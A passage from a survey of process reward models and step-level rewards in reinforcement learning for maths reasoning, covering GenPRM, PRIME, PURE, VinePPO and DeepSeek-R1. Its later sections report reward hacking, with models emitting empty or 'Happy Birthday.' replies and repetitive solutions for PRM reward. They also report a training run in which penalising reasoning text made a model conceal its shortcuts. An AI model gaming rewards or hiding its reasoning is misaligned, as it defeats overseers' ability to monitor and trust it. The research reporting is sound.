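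[log *p*(right | question, step) − log *p*(right | question)] − [log *p*(wrong | question, step) − log *p*(wrong | question)]

Suppose the right answer is 12 and a tempting wrong answer is 10:

| Step | Probability of 12 | Probability of 10 | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Useful | 0.20 → 0.40 | 0.30 → 0.15 | 0.69 + 0.69 = 1.39 |
| Harmful | 0.20 → 0.10 | 0.30 → 0.45 | −0.69 − 0.41 = −1.10 |
| Raises both equally | 0.20 → 0.30 | 0.30 → 0.45 | 0.41 − 0.41 = 0 |

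The last row shows why the method needs the wrong answer. A step can make any numerical answer more likely without favouring the right one, for example by saying that the result comes next. When the team used only the right-answer term, the resulting PRM scored a correct step above a wrong one 42% of the time, which is worse than chance. With both terms, the figure was 77%.

The team averaged over four wrong answers, mostly written by the model, and four wordings of the prompt. They labelled 80,000 of Math-Shepherd's solutions with Qwen3-8B-Base and trained a PRM from Qwen3-4B-Base. Labelling took 84% less time and generated 98% fewer tokens than using eight rollouts per step, and the PRM's F1 on ProcessBench was 34.6, against 27.7 with rollouts. Using rollouts for only the first step, where the probabilities are noisiest, raised the F1 to 36.8 and still saved 70% of the time.

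These scores are low, even though Lee and colleagues chose the cut-off between right and wrong steps that worked best on each benchmark. The original Math-Shepherd PRM, with its 2023 models, reached 31.5. The method estimates progress towards a known answer with less computation. As with Setlur and colleagues' advantage, a correct step that adds no new information gets a value near zero. Lee and colleagues then rescale the rewards so that the median step gets a label of 0.5, even if most steps are correct.

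### Verifiers that write out a check

A generative verifier writes out its reasoning before it scores a step, so it can use more computation on hard steps. In *GenPRM*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained one to analyse each step in words, write a short Python program that tests it, read the program's output and then answer "Yes" or "No". The probability of "Yes" is the step's score. The verifier can also check a step several times and average the scores.

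The team used only 23,000 training examples, but each took a lot of compute to produce. They sampled up to 2,048 solutions per MATH problem and ran 32 to 128 rollouts from each step. A step passed if the success rate after it was at least 80% of the rate before it, so a fall from 60% to 50% was acceptable but a fall from 60% to 40% was not. QwQ-32B wrote the analyses and programs. The team then applied consensus filtering, as Zhang and colleagues had, and discarded about half of the solutions.

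| Verifier | ProcessBench F1, one check | F1, eight checks |
|---|---|---|
| GenPRM-1.5B | 57.3 | 63.4 |
| GenPRM-7B | 75.2 | 80.5 |
| GenPRM-32B | 77.6 | 82.6 |
| 7B, same labels, no written check | 60.0 | – |
| QwQ-32B, prompted | 83.7 | – |

The 7B verifier gained 15 points from writing out its check, and most of the gain came from the analysis in words. With eight checks, the verifier scored 78.8 when trained only on written analyses, 69.6 when trained only on code, and 80.5 when trained on both. Running code provides information from outside the model, but it contributed little here, perhaps because few errors in these solutions are simple miscalculations.

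QwQ-32B scored higher than every version of GenPRM, so the results seem to come mainly from transferring a strong model's checking ability to smaller ones. The starting models were distilled from DeepSeek-R1, so they had already learned to reason from another strong model. Zhao and colleagues found that majority voting selected answers to a set of AMC problems better than GenPRM did when the token budget was small, but GenPRM did better when it was large.

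*STEPWISER* (Xiong, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) is a better test of whether training can add something, because no stronger model wrote its checks. The team started with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as generator, completer and verifier. They used a 70B Llama model only to divide sample solutions into coherent steps, and trained the 7B model on these examples to divide its own. They ran 16 rollouts after each step and labelled the step using Setlur and colleagues' mixture of success rate and progress. The verifier then wrote an analysis and a verdict, and was trained by reinforcement learning with a reward when the verdict matched the label.

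This verifier scored 61.9 on ProcessBench, while a classifier trained on the same labels scored 39.7. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 32.6 when prompted without further training. In tests with a similar kind of label, the full method scored 60.5, and reinforcement learning without the written analysis scored 47.9. With a 1.5B model, the analysis raised the score by only 1.9 points, from 34.3 to 36.2. The analysis apparently helps much only if the base model can reason well enough to use it.

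The rollouts and the answer key do add information here, because they show which of the verifier's judgements agree with the outcomes. The verifier then learns to reason towards those judgements. For the 7B model, this took about 14 days of labelling and five days of training on eight A100 chips.

Xiong and colleagues used the verifier to reject bad steps while the generator was writing, with up to five attempts at each step. Accuracy on MATH500 rose from 73.3% to 78.3%, compared with 76.9% for the classifier. They didn't compare this with majority voting, which could have used the compute spent on discarded steps and the verifier's analyses.

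### Whole solutions or single steps?

Generative verifiers can also judge a whole solution with one verdict. *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compared classifiers and generative verifiers, each trained on either final answers or step labels, under the same conditions. In mathematics, with PRM800K's human labels, the step classifier beat the outcome classifier, as Lightman and colleagues had found. The generative verifier that judged whole solutions did slightly better in best-of-N than the one trained on step labels.

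The results changed on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test that covers 14 fields, including law and health. The two classifiers did about equally well. The generative step verifier was the weakest of the four, and the generative verifier of whole solutions was the best overall. It was also the best on a graduate-level science test and with several different generators.

The team gives two main reasons. The first is the length of solutions. If a verifier wrongly rejects 3% of correct steps, it will reject 14% of correct five-step solutions and 46% of correct twenty-step ones. Step verifiers also stop at the first mistake, so they reject solutions that later recover from it. The second is the quality of the training data. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, rather than human annotators, labelled the steps outside mathematics. The team kept a written check only if its verdicts matched those labels, which removed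 many long solutions. This left 94,000 examples for the step verifier, compared with 172,000 for the verifier of whole solutions.

Neither explanation is complete. The generative step verifier's gain over majority voting tended to be smaller in fields with longer solutions (a correlation of −0.61), but the step classifier's gain was almost unrelated to solution length (−0.06). Relaxing the filter kept more training examples but didn't improve the results.

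The tests also score verdicts by the final answer alone, which puts step checkers at a disadvantage, as in Zhang and colleagues' best-of-8 test. The comparison is therefore good evidence about selecting answers but weak evidence about finding errors. A verifier that gives a single verdict can still depend on the steps. The outcome verifiers became much less accurate when the team replaced the intermediate steps with steps from other solutions.

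### Where the verifier's knowledge comes from

These are the models in each role. For the methods without written verdicts, the judge column gives the model whose probabilities supply the label.

| Method | Generator of the training solutions | Completer | Judge | Starting weights of the verifier | Known answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScalePRM | Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | None | Qwen3-32B | Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | No |
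| Unsupervised PRM | GPT-4 | None | Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | No |
| Contrastive mutual information | Math-Shepherd's 7B and 13B models | None | Qwen3-8B-Base | Qwen3-4B-Base | Yes |
| GenPRM | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | QwQ-32B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill, 1.5B to 32B | Yes |
| StepWiser | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | The same model | None | The same model | Yes |
| Multi-domain comparison, main setting | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | None | Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct for labels, QwQ-32B for written checks | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | Yes |

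The two methods that need no answer key for new problems still rely on known answers indirectly. Qwen's developers trained the judging models on problems with checkable answers, and the models' ability to judge comes partly from that training.

*Is PRM Necessary?* (2025) found that models trained only to solve problems also become good at spotting wrong steps. This may explain how QwQ-32B, which was used in two of these projects, learned to check steps. The ProcessBench scores of QwQ-32B (83.7) and o1-mini (87.9) fit this finding well, since neither model had special training for the benchmark. If the finding holds generally, much of what a PRM learns from a strong judge is a by-product of training that judge to get answers right.

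Skill at solving problems isn't enough to make a model a good judge of solutions. Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct solves 83.6% of MATH500, compared with 75.5% for the general Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, but as a prompted judge on ProcessBench it scores 19.9 to the general model's 32.6. The 72B versions show the same pattern, with ProcessBench scores of 45.5 for the mathematical model and 61.2 for the general one. Specialised training can evidently make a model better at mathematics but worse at following an instruction to check someone else's work.

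## Reinforcement learning with and without step rewards: PRIME and DeepSeek-R1

In most of the experiments so far, verifiers chose among finished solutions. Reinforcement learning tests a verifier harder, because the model keeps adapting to whatever earns a high score. Step rewards helped in Math-Shepherd's PPO experiment, but the PRM was no longer good enough to supervise the improved model. In early 2025, PRIME addressed this problem by retraining the PRM throughout reinforcement learning, using only final-answer labels, while the Chinese company DeepSeek responded by giving up on PRMs and rewarding its model, DeepSeek-R1, for right answers.

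### Step scores without step labels

PRIME uses an implicit PRM, which Yuan and colleagues had introduced a few months earlier. They train a verifier on final answers only and then read step scores out of it. The method needs two copies of a language model, a reference model that stays fixed and a second copy that learns. The score of a solution *y* is

*r*(*y*) = *β* × log [π(*y*) / π_ref(*y*)]

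Here π(*y*) and π_ref(*y*) are the probabilities that the trained model and the reference model assign to the text of the solution, and *β* is a scaling constant, set to 0.05 in the experiments. PRIME's version of the training treats σ(*r*(*y*)) as the predicted probability that the final answer is right and minimizes the cross-entropy. The trained model therefore learns to assign higher probabilities than the reference model to solutions with right answers, and lower probabilities to solutions with wrong answers.

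A language model's probability for a text is the product of its probabilities for each token, the word fragments it writes one at a time. The logarithm turns this product into a sum, so the score can be split up at any point. The partial sum after step *t* is

*q*(*t*) = *β* × log [π(steps 1 to *t*) / π_ref(steps 1 to *t*)]

and the reward for step *t* is *q*(*t*) − *q*(*t* − 1). For example, let *β* be 1, and suppose the trained model finds three steps 2, 0.25 and 1.5 times as probable as the reference model does. Their rewards are 0.69, −1.39 and 0.41, so the second step looks like the mistake.

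The partial sum also predicts how the solution will end. Yuan and colleagues prove that

exp(*q*(*t*)/*β*) = the average of exp(*r*(*y*)/*β*) over the reference model's completions from step *t*

For a finished solution, the ratio π/π_ref equals the ratio for the first *t* steps times the ratio for the remaining steps. When the reference model generates the remaining steps, their ratio averages exactly 1, because weighting each continuation by π_ref cancels the denominator and the trained model's probabilities add up to 1.

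Suppose *β* is 1 and the ratio after some step is 2, so *q* is 0.69. The reference model might complete the solution in two equally likely ways, with ratios of 3 and 1 for the whole solution. These ratios average 2, as the formula requires. The scores of the two completions are 1.10 and 0, so *q* lies between their average (0.55), which corresponds to a soft label, and their maximum (1.10), which corresponds to a hard label. Yuan and colleagues argue that an implicit PRM could therefore avoid both the underestimates of soft labels and the overestimates of hard ones.

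This guarantee is limited because the formula holds for any two language models, trained or not, and relates the step scores only to the verifier's own score for the whole solution. If the verifier scores a solution wrongly, its step scores will be consistent with that wrong score.

In the experiments, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct generated eight solutions to each of about 33,000 problems and also provided the verifier's starting weights. The table gives best-of-N accuracy on MATH500, averaged over three generators and three sample sizes.

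| Verifier | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, no further training | 45.8% |
| Math-Shepherd's method, same training solutions | 47.8% |
| Implicit PRM, trained on single solutions with cross-entropy | 48.4% |
| Implicit PRM, trained on pairs of right and wrong solutions | 50.4% |

The best implicit PRM beat Math-Shepherd's method by 2.6 points with a small fraction of the compute. The cross-entropy version beat majority voting only when it weighted the votes, not when it picked a single solution. Adding Math-Shepherd's step labels in a second round of training brought no improvement, though Yuan and colleagues warn that the labels were noisy and that there may be better ways to use them.

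### Retraining the verifier during reinforcement learning

*Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) introduced PRIME, which updates an implicit PRM throughout reinforcement learning. An ordinary PRM would need new step labels for the model's latest solutions at every update. An implicit PRM needs only a record of which final answers were right, which the training program has already checked.

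The team fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-7B on worked solutions and made three copies of the result: the model to be trained, the implicit PRM and the reference model. Each round of training then goes as follows:

1. The model writes four solutions to each of 256 problems.
2. A program checks the final answers and drops problems on which the model's success rate is too high or too low.
3. The implicit PRM scores every token of the remaining solutions.
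4. The PRM trains on the same solutions, with the checked answers as labels.
5. PPO updates the model, using both the token scores and the answer checks.

At the start, the PRM and the reference model are identical, so the process reward for every token is zero. Training therefore begins as ordinary outcome-based reinforcement learning, and the PRM begins to provide step rewards as it learns.

The credit for a token at position *t* has two parts:

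*A*(*t*) = sum of (*r*(*s*) − *b*) from *s* = *t* to the end + (*R* − average *R* of the other solutions)

*R* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, *r*(*s*) is the implicit reward of token *s*, and *b* is the average token reward in the model's other solutions to the same problem. (The full formula can also discount later tokens.) If one of four solutions is right, the last part is 1 for that solution and −1/3 for the others. It is the same for every token in a solution, and the token rewards then shift credit among those tokens.

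The only labels behind PRIME's step rewards come from the answer key. The PRM rewards each token based on what right and wrong solutions to other problems had in common. This may help the model learn faster, but the rewards aren't independent evidence that a particular step is correct.

### What PRIME gained

Cui and colleagues compared PRIME with the same training using only answer checks. They tested single answers on five mathematics and two programming benchmarks. The mathematics averages below come from the individual benchmark results.

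| Model | Mathematics | All seven benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| After fine-tuning, before reinforcement learning | 32.4% | 28.8% |
| Answer checks only, 240 steps | 42.4% | 36.9% |
| PRIME, 240 steps | 45.7% | 41.0% |
| PRIME, 592 steps | 48.9% | 43.9% |

The abstract reports an average improvement of 15.1 points, the difference between the first and last rows. At 240 steps, where a direct comparison is possible, answer checks alone account for 10.0 of the 13.3 points gained in mathematics, and step rewards account for the other 3.3, or a quarter. Over all seven benchmarks, step rewards account for a third of the gain.

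These figures depend on when the team measured them. PRIME averaged 36.5% at 160 steps, slightly less than at 80, before rising to 41.0% at 240. But it also led by 3.7 points in a run of 800 steps and by about 4.4 points with 16 solutions per problem instead of four, so the advantage is probably real.

PRIME also learned faster, reaching the other run's final training reward in 40% of the steps. Each step took 680 seconds instead of 531 because the PRM has to train too, but PRIME still needed only about half the time overall. The 6.9% improvement that Cui and colleagues report is in this training reward, not in test accuracy.

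They tested several parts of the design:

- **Starting weights.** The fine-tuned model was a better starting point for the PRM than a PRM already trained on 500,000 extra solutions. Cui and colleagues suspect this is because the extra solutions came from other models.
- **Updating.** A PRM that stayed fixed began with high accuracy but got worse at telling right solutions from wrong ones as the model changed. PRMs that kept training got better.
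- **Use of the scores.** The scores helped more as rewards than as estimates of how well the model would do from a given point.
- **Algorithm.** PRIME also improved three other reinforcement learning algorithms, including standard PPO.

The result on starting weights fits the earlier finding that labels on a generator's own solutions can be more useful than better labels on another model's solutions.

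PRIME's final model also scored higher in mathematics than Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct (48.9% against 43.8%), which Alibaba trained from the same base model. According to Cui and colleagues, Alibaba used 2.5 million fine-tuning examples and a 72B reward model, while PRIME used 230,000 examples and no separately trained reward model. This shows that PRIME's recipe needs relatively few resources, but the two projects differ in too many ways to attribute the higher score to the step rewards.

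PRIME still needs answers that a program can check. *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (2025) adapts implicit step rewards to models that act over several turns. It trains the implicit PRM to prefer the better of two attempts at the same task, so the attempts don't have to be labeled right or wrong.

### How models exploit step rewards

Reward hacking means earning a high reward without doing the task. In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) documented several cases of this in a model trained with rewards from a PRM. The PRM, based on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, was trained on the human labels of PRM800K, so mistakes in automatic labelling can't explain the failures. It was also a fairly good verifier. When it was used to choose among 1,024 solutions per problem from a 7B DeepSeek model, it scored 62.6% on MATH, compared with 57.4% for majority voting.

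Reinforcement learning normally gives each step credit for its own reward plus all the rewards that follow. Cheng and colleagues show the effect of this on a wrong solution to a problem about rotating a complex number. The first three steps only discuss how to approach the problem. The rewards in the first column are derived from the credits they report.

| Step | PRM's reward | Credit from the sum | Credit after the repair |
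|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (planning) | 0.97 | 2.54 | −0.14 |
| 2 (planning) | 0.75 | 1.57 | −0.19 |
| 3 (planning) | 0.99 | 0.82 | −0.23 |
| 4 | 0.90 | −0.17 | −0.27 |
| 5 (first error) | −0.53 | −1.07 | −0.32 |
| 6 | 0.70 | −0.54 | −0.21 |
| 7 | −0.70 | −1.24 | −0.25 |
| 8 | −0.22 | −0.54 | −0.08 |
| 9 | −0.32 | −0.32 | −0.05 |

The PRM's judgements are reasonable, since nothing is wrong with the planning. But positive credit makes a step more likely and negative credit makes it less likely, so the model learned to plan more and solve less, until it wrote only plans. Training collapsed after 25 steps, and by step 80 the model's average score had fallen to about 30%, below the 39.5% it started with.

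The team's repair, called PURE, values a solution by its worst step, as the minimum rule does when a PRM ranks solutions. Before adding up the rewards, PURE replaces each one with

*r*\*(*i*) = *r*(*i*) × exp(−*r*(*i*)/*T*) / Σ exp(−*r*(*j*)/*T*)

Lower rewards get larger weights, and as *T* shrinks, the sum approaches the lowest reward. In the example, where *T* is 1, every step now gets negative credit, and the first error gets the most. A long solution also can't build up a large total from many easy steps.

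With this change, step rewards worked about as well as answer checks. The table gives average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks, with one answer per problem. The last column is for a model that received PRM rewards on all 8,000 training problems and answer checks on about 800 of them.

| Starting model | Before training | Answer checks only | PRM only | PRM and some answer checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
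| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5% | 40.6% | 40.3% | 43.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6% | 43.8% | 45.6% | 47.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5% | 48.3% | 49.3% | 53.3% |

The 53.3% is less impressive than it looks because it depends on a score of 82.5% on a set of 40 AMC problems, where the two other versions scored 60.0%. Without that benchmark, the three versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B average 45.3%, 45.4% and 46.0%. The combined reward leads more convincingly with the other two starting models, where it stays more than three points ahead of answer checks. The team also reported the best checkpoint from each run, which tends to raise all the scores.

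Cheng and colleagues list PRIME's final model at 48.9%. Their own run, which used only answer checks and far fewer training problems, reached 48.3% from the same base model. That base model scored 39.5% in their tests, well above the 32.4% at which PRIME's reinforcement learning began. Much of PRIME's headline improvement may therefore have made up for accuracy lost in fine-tuning or for differences in prompting. Gains on Qwen2.5-Math are also hard to interpret, since even random rewards have raised its scores.

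PURE delayed reward hacking but didn't end it. When the PRM was the only source of reward, the model eventually answered problems with "Thank you.", "Happy Birthday." or nothing at all, in one run after 270 training steps. The PRM scores text from left to right without information about what follows, so a harmless opening gets a high score even when no solution comes after it. Gadetsky and colleagues' models exploited much the same weakness. In another version of the training, the formula penalized solutions with more steps, so the model learned to put its whole solution into one very long step.

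Including some answer checks prevented the empty replies, but bad solutions can still pass them. When the team doubled the weight of the PRM's rewards, training collapsed at step 365, just after the model began to produce long, repetitive solutions that still ended in the right answer. These solutions passed the answer check, and the PRM's training data contained no such repetition.

Rewards can also distort what a model writes about its own behaviour. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, Dragan and Popa (2026) describe a Google training run that accidentally applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), reports that words related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of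 shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the penalty was computed without access to the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed about as frequent as before. The penalized run was small and not part of any released model's training. A PRM scores whether a step is mathematically correct, not whether the model admits to something, but like this penalty it puts direct pressure on the text of the reasoning. A model could therefore learn to write steps that score well with a PRM without reasoning any better. A reward for the final answer alone doesn't exert this pressure directly.

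### Credit from fresh rollouts

Training can give credit to individual steps without a PRM. PPO normally relies on a second network, trained alongside the model, to predict success from each point in a solution. Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (*VinePPO*, 2024) found that this network predicts poorly in mathematical reasoning, and they replaced its predictions with rollouts. The current model completes the solution several times from each step, and a step's credit is the change in the success rate from before the step to after it. This is the advantage that Setlur and colleagues used, except that it is estimated with the model being trained instead of a separate prover.

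Math-Shepherd turned the same kind of counts into labels, but VinePPO uses them once and discards them. It has no trained verifier whose errors the model could exploit, and its estimates can't go out of date because they always come from the current model. With the model as its own prover, the method still rewards only the outcome, but it measures each step's contribution more accurately, so good steps in a failed solution aren't penalized for a later mistake.

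VinePPO consistently outperformed both PPO and methods that give every token the same credit on several mathematics tasks, but it requires more computation. Cui and colleagues estimate that methods of this kind need about ten times as many rollouts as methods that sample only whole solutions, and training has to generate new rollouts at every update.

### DeepSeek-R1's answer checks

*DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a much simpler reward. It was released in January 2025 and later published in *Nature*. The team trained DeepSeek-V3-Base, a pretrained model with 671 billion parameters, using reinforcement learning without any fine-tuning beforehand. During training, they rewarded the resulting model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, for correct answers or code that passed its tests, and separately for putting its reasoning and answer in the required format.

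The algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), compares solutions to the same problem. Each solution's credit is

*A* = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

The team sampled 16 solutions per problem. If four are correct, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, ignoring the format reward. Each correct solution then gets a credit of 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. Every token in a solution gets the same credit, including tokens in any mistaken steps of a solution that reaches the correct answer.

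During training, accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9% with one answer per problem. Majority voting over 16 answers raised it to 86.7%. DeepSeek-V3, the company's instruction-tuned model from the same base, scored 39.2%. Unlike most of the main gains reported for PRMs, the rise to 77.9% doesn't include any gain from sampling many answers. Voting alone gave GPT-4o a much smaller gain, from 9.3% to 13.4% with 64 samples.

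DeepSeek-R1-Zero also learned to write much longer solutions, check its work and try other approaches, although the team never rewarded any of this directly. Its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed languages. For DeepSeek-R1, the team added fine-tuning on readable examples and further training on general tasks. The resulting model scored 79.8% on AIME 2024 and 97.3% on MATH500. The reward for mathematics still came from rules. The team used learned reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness, but only in the last 400 steps, because longer training with them could lead to reward hacking.

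Guo and colleagues tried PRMs and list them among their unsuccessful attempts. They found that steps are difficult to define in general reasoning, that automatic step labels could be unsatisfactory, and that human labelling doesn't scale. They also considered reward hacking inevitable once a learned PRM provides the reward, and retraining the PRM takes extra compute and complicates training. They accept that PRMs are good at ranking solutions and guiding searches, but judged the advantage in large-scale reinforcement learning too small to justify the extra compute.

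The other experiments support much of this criticism. Zhang and colleagues' audit found serious errors in rollout labels, and models exploited PURE's PRM even though its labels came from people. PRIME answers some of the objections, since it scores tokens instead of steps, needs no step labels, and updating its PRM adds only 28% to the time per training step. But its results come from a 7B model, and Guo and colleagues give no accuracy figures for their own PRM experiments, so it is hard to say whether PRIME's gain would hold at DeepSeek's scale. Guo and colleagues also write that their failures don't prove that such methods can't work.

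Guo and colleagues also gave up on tree search for training. They blamed the enormous number of possible continuations and the difficulty of training a value model good enough to guide the search. In the same month, Guan and colleagues reported success with tree search in *rStar-Math*. They used a smaller model, short solutions divided into code steps, and a stronger model's solutions for the first round, which probably made the search easier.

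Cui and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the leading models relied mainly on rewards for checkable outcomes. In their 2026 survey, Yang and colleagues still describe these rewards as the most direct way to get feedback at scale, and learned rewards as proxies that models can exploit. No public report from 2026 appears to establish whether the leading laboratories reward individual steps.

### A stronger base or a stronger teacher

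The models in the three training methods and in Yuan and colleagues' experiments were:

| Role | Implicit PRM | PRIME | PURE | DeepSeek-R1-Zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generator | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for training; three models for testing | Fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B; Qwen2.5-Math, 1.5B and 7B | DeepSeek-V3-Base, 671B |
| Completer | None | None | None | None |
| Judge | None | None | None; people labelled the steps | None |
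| Starting weights of the verifier | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | The same fine-tuned model | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | No learned verifier for mathematics |

Reinforcement learning without a PRM still depends on a strong base model. Guo and colleagues first tried it on a 7B model and a 16B model, and neither improved meaningfully on AIME. Their answers became repetitive as they got longer. Models with 32, 230 and 671 billion parameters did improve, and the team recommends large models for testing reinforcement learning without prior fine-tuning.

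Factors other than size also matter. In a later experiment, the team trained Qwen2-Math-7B for about 10,000 updates, and it scored 22.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9% for Alibaba's instruction-tuned version. The base model's extra training on mathematics apparently made it a better starting point than the earlier 7B model.

The team also tested whether a smaller model does better after reinforcement learning or after fine-tuning on a stronger model's solutions. They trained Qwen2.5-32B with reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and science problems for more than 10,000 steps. For comparison, they fine-tuned a 32B Qwen model on 800,000 examples produced with DeepSeek-R1, without reinforcement learning, and did the same with smaller models.

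| Model | Training | AIME 2024, one answer | AIME 2024, vote over 64 | MATH500, one answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 32B | Reinforcement learning | 47.0% | 60.0% | 91.6% |
| Qwen, 32B | DeepSeek-R1's solutions | 72.6% | 83.3% | 94.3% |
| Qwen, 7B | DeepSeek-R1's solutions | 55.5% | 83.3% | 92.8% |
| Qwen, 1.5B | DeepSeek-R1's solutions | 28.9% | 52.7% | 83.9% |

The 32B model scored 25.6 points higher on AIME when trained on the stronger model's solutions than when trained with reinforcement learning, and voting didn't close the gap. Even the 7B model trained on those solutions outscored the 32B model trained with reinforcement learning. For comparison, step rewards added 3.3 points to PRIME's mathematics average.

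This is strong evidence for the value of a good teacher, but the teacher combined a larger base model with its own reinforcement learning and fine-tuning. DeepSeek-R1-Zero offers a closer test of the base model because, like the 32B model, it learned by reinforcement learning without a teacher's solutions. It scored 77.9%, about 31 points more than the 32B model. The two base models also differed in pretraining data, so size may not explain the whole difference.

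Guo and colleagues believe that pretraining had already given DeepSeek-V3-Base much of the ability it needed. Its training data contained a lot of mathematics and code, as well as web pages with many answers written by OpenAI's models, though the team says it did not include these answers on purpose. The base model could therefore already write plausible solutions, and reinforcement learning could make the good ones more likely.

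## Tests that separate the base model from the verifier and the reward

Guo and colleagues believe that DeepSeek-V3-Base already had much of the ability it needed. For any model, a high score after training, or after a verifier has chosen the answer, doesn't show where the ability came from. Researchers have studied this by changing the generator, the reward or the test problems while keeping most of the experiment the same. Only the experiments that change the generator test PRMs directly. The others concern rewards for final answers, but they matter here because PRIME, PURE and many best-of-N comparisons use the same Qwen models and benchmarks.

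### The same verifiers with three generators

Jia and colleagues trained six PRMs from the same starting weights, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, and had each one choose among solutions from three generators. Their own method, LCA, has the PRM estimate the chance that each partial solution contains an error, then trains a weighted average of these estimates to predict whether the final answer is wrong. The highest estimates get the largest weights because a single wrong step can make the whole solution wrong.

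LCA needs no completer, judge or step labels. It learned from the solutions in Math-Shepherd's public dataset. The table gives accuracy on MATH500 with 64 samples per problem.

| Method | Mistral-7B-Instruct | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority voting | 22.8% | 63.2% | 70.6% |
| Implicit PRM | 17.6% | 62.8% | 69.2% |
| Math-Shepherd's method | 33.2% | 65.4% | 69.6% |
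| SCAN | 33.6% | 66.4% | 69.2% |
| OmegaPRM | 17.2% | 57.4% | 68.4% |
| PQM, trained to rank steps | 28.8% | 60.4% | 70.4% |
| LCA | 35.4% | 67.8% | 71.4% |

LCA's lead over the vote falls from 12.6 points with Mistral to 4.6 with Llama and 0.8 with Qwen. That last lead is four problems out of 500, and the other five PRMs all do worse than the vote with Qwen. A single answer scores 44.6% with Llama and 65.8% with Qwen. Voting alone provides 80% of LCA's gain over a single answer with Llama and 86% with Qwen.

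A better generator leaves fewer errors to correct, but that explains only part of the decline, because the verifier's advantage also shrinks as a share of those errors. LCA's net gain was 16% of the problems that the vote got wrong with Mistral, 13% with Llama and 3% with Qwen.

The gap in mathematical knowledge between verifier and generator is probably a major reason. Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct solves 83.6% of MATH500 by itself, more than any combination in the table. As a verifier, it is much stronger than Mistral is as a generator. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct is closer to it in ability and comes from the same family, so the two may share blind spots. Zhou and colleagues also found that errors by strong generators are harder to detect, and LCA's training used solutions from older, weaker models.

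But good starting weights aren't sufficient. With Mistral, the implicit PRM and OmegaPRM scored more than five points below the vote, although they started from the same weights as LCA. The six PRMs' scores span 18.2 points with Mistral, 10.4 with Llama and 3.0 with Qwen. A large difference between training methods on a weak generator may therefore not carry over to a strong one.

Which method does better also depends on the number of samples. With eight samples from Qwen, the implicit PRM beat the vote by 70.4% to 67.8%. With 64, the vote rose to 70.6% and the PRM fell to 69.2%.

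Jia and colleagues also changed the verifier's starting weights and tested the PRMs on ProcessBench. Starting from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct instead of the 7B Qwen model lowered the average F1 by 1.6 to 7.9 points, depending on the training method. The gap between the best and worst methods was 12.4 points with the Qwen weights and 15.8 with the Llama weights. The training signal therefore mattered more for finding errors than the starting weights did, as in Zhang and colleagues' audit. LCA had the highest score with both models, but its 40.2 with Qwen is far below the 56.5 that Zhang and colleagues got from human labels.

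### Random and wrong rewards

Another control tests whether reinforcement learning needs a correct reward. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO and varied only the reward rule. The model scored 49.4% on MATH500 before training.

| What earns the reward | Gain on MATH500, points | Gain on AIME 2024, points |
|---|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 | 15.3 |
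| The untrained model's most common answer | 27.1 | – |
| A common wrong answer | 24.1 | 10.2 |
| A coin toss | 21.4 | 10.2 |
| Any answer in the required box | 13.8 | 10.3 |

Rewarding answers at random produced 74% as much gain on MATH500 as rewarding correct answers. It still worked when the chance of a reward was 0.1%, but not when it was zero, because the model then had nothing to learn from.

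This is surprising because GRPO compares each reward with the group's average, so random rewards should push every kind of solution up as often as down. Shao and colleagues trace the effect to clipping, a rule that limits how far one round of updates can change a token's probability. Once the probability passes the limit, only rewards that would push it back have any effect.

If the algorithm limits changes in a token's probability to 20% in either direction, a token at 50% can drift between 40% and 60%, and the algorithm corrects it when it passes either limit. A token at 90% would have an upper limit of 108%, which no probability can reach, so the algorithm corrects it upward when it falls too far but never downward. Over many updates, the model's most likely tokens become even more likely, whether or not the reward contains any information.

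The 2026 revision of *Spurious Rewards* attributes the gains from random rewards mainly to clipping. Without clipping, random rewards no longer produced a reliable gain, although some runs improved by chance.

One of these habits, writing Python code, is useful for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The model wrote code in 65% of its MATH500 solutions, although it could not run the code and had to predict the output itself. It got 60.9% of these solutions right, compared with 28.0% of the others. After training with random or wrong rewards, it used code in more than 90% of solutions.

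The model might have used code on easier problems, so the team also made it start every solution with "Let's solve this using Python." Accuracy rose from 49.4% to 64.4% without any training. This 15-point gain is about half of the gain from reinforcement learning with correct answers. The same sentence lowered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's score from 36.8% to 15.2%.

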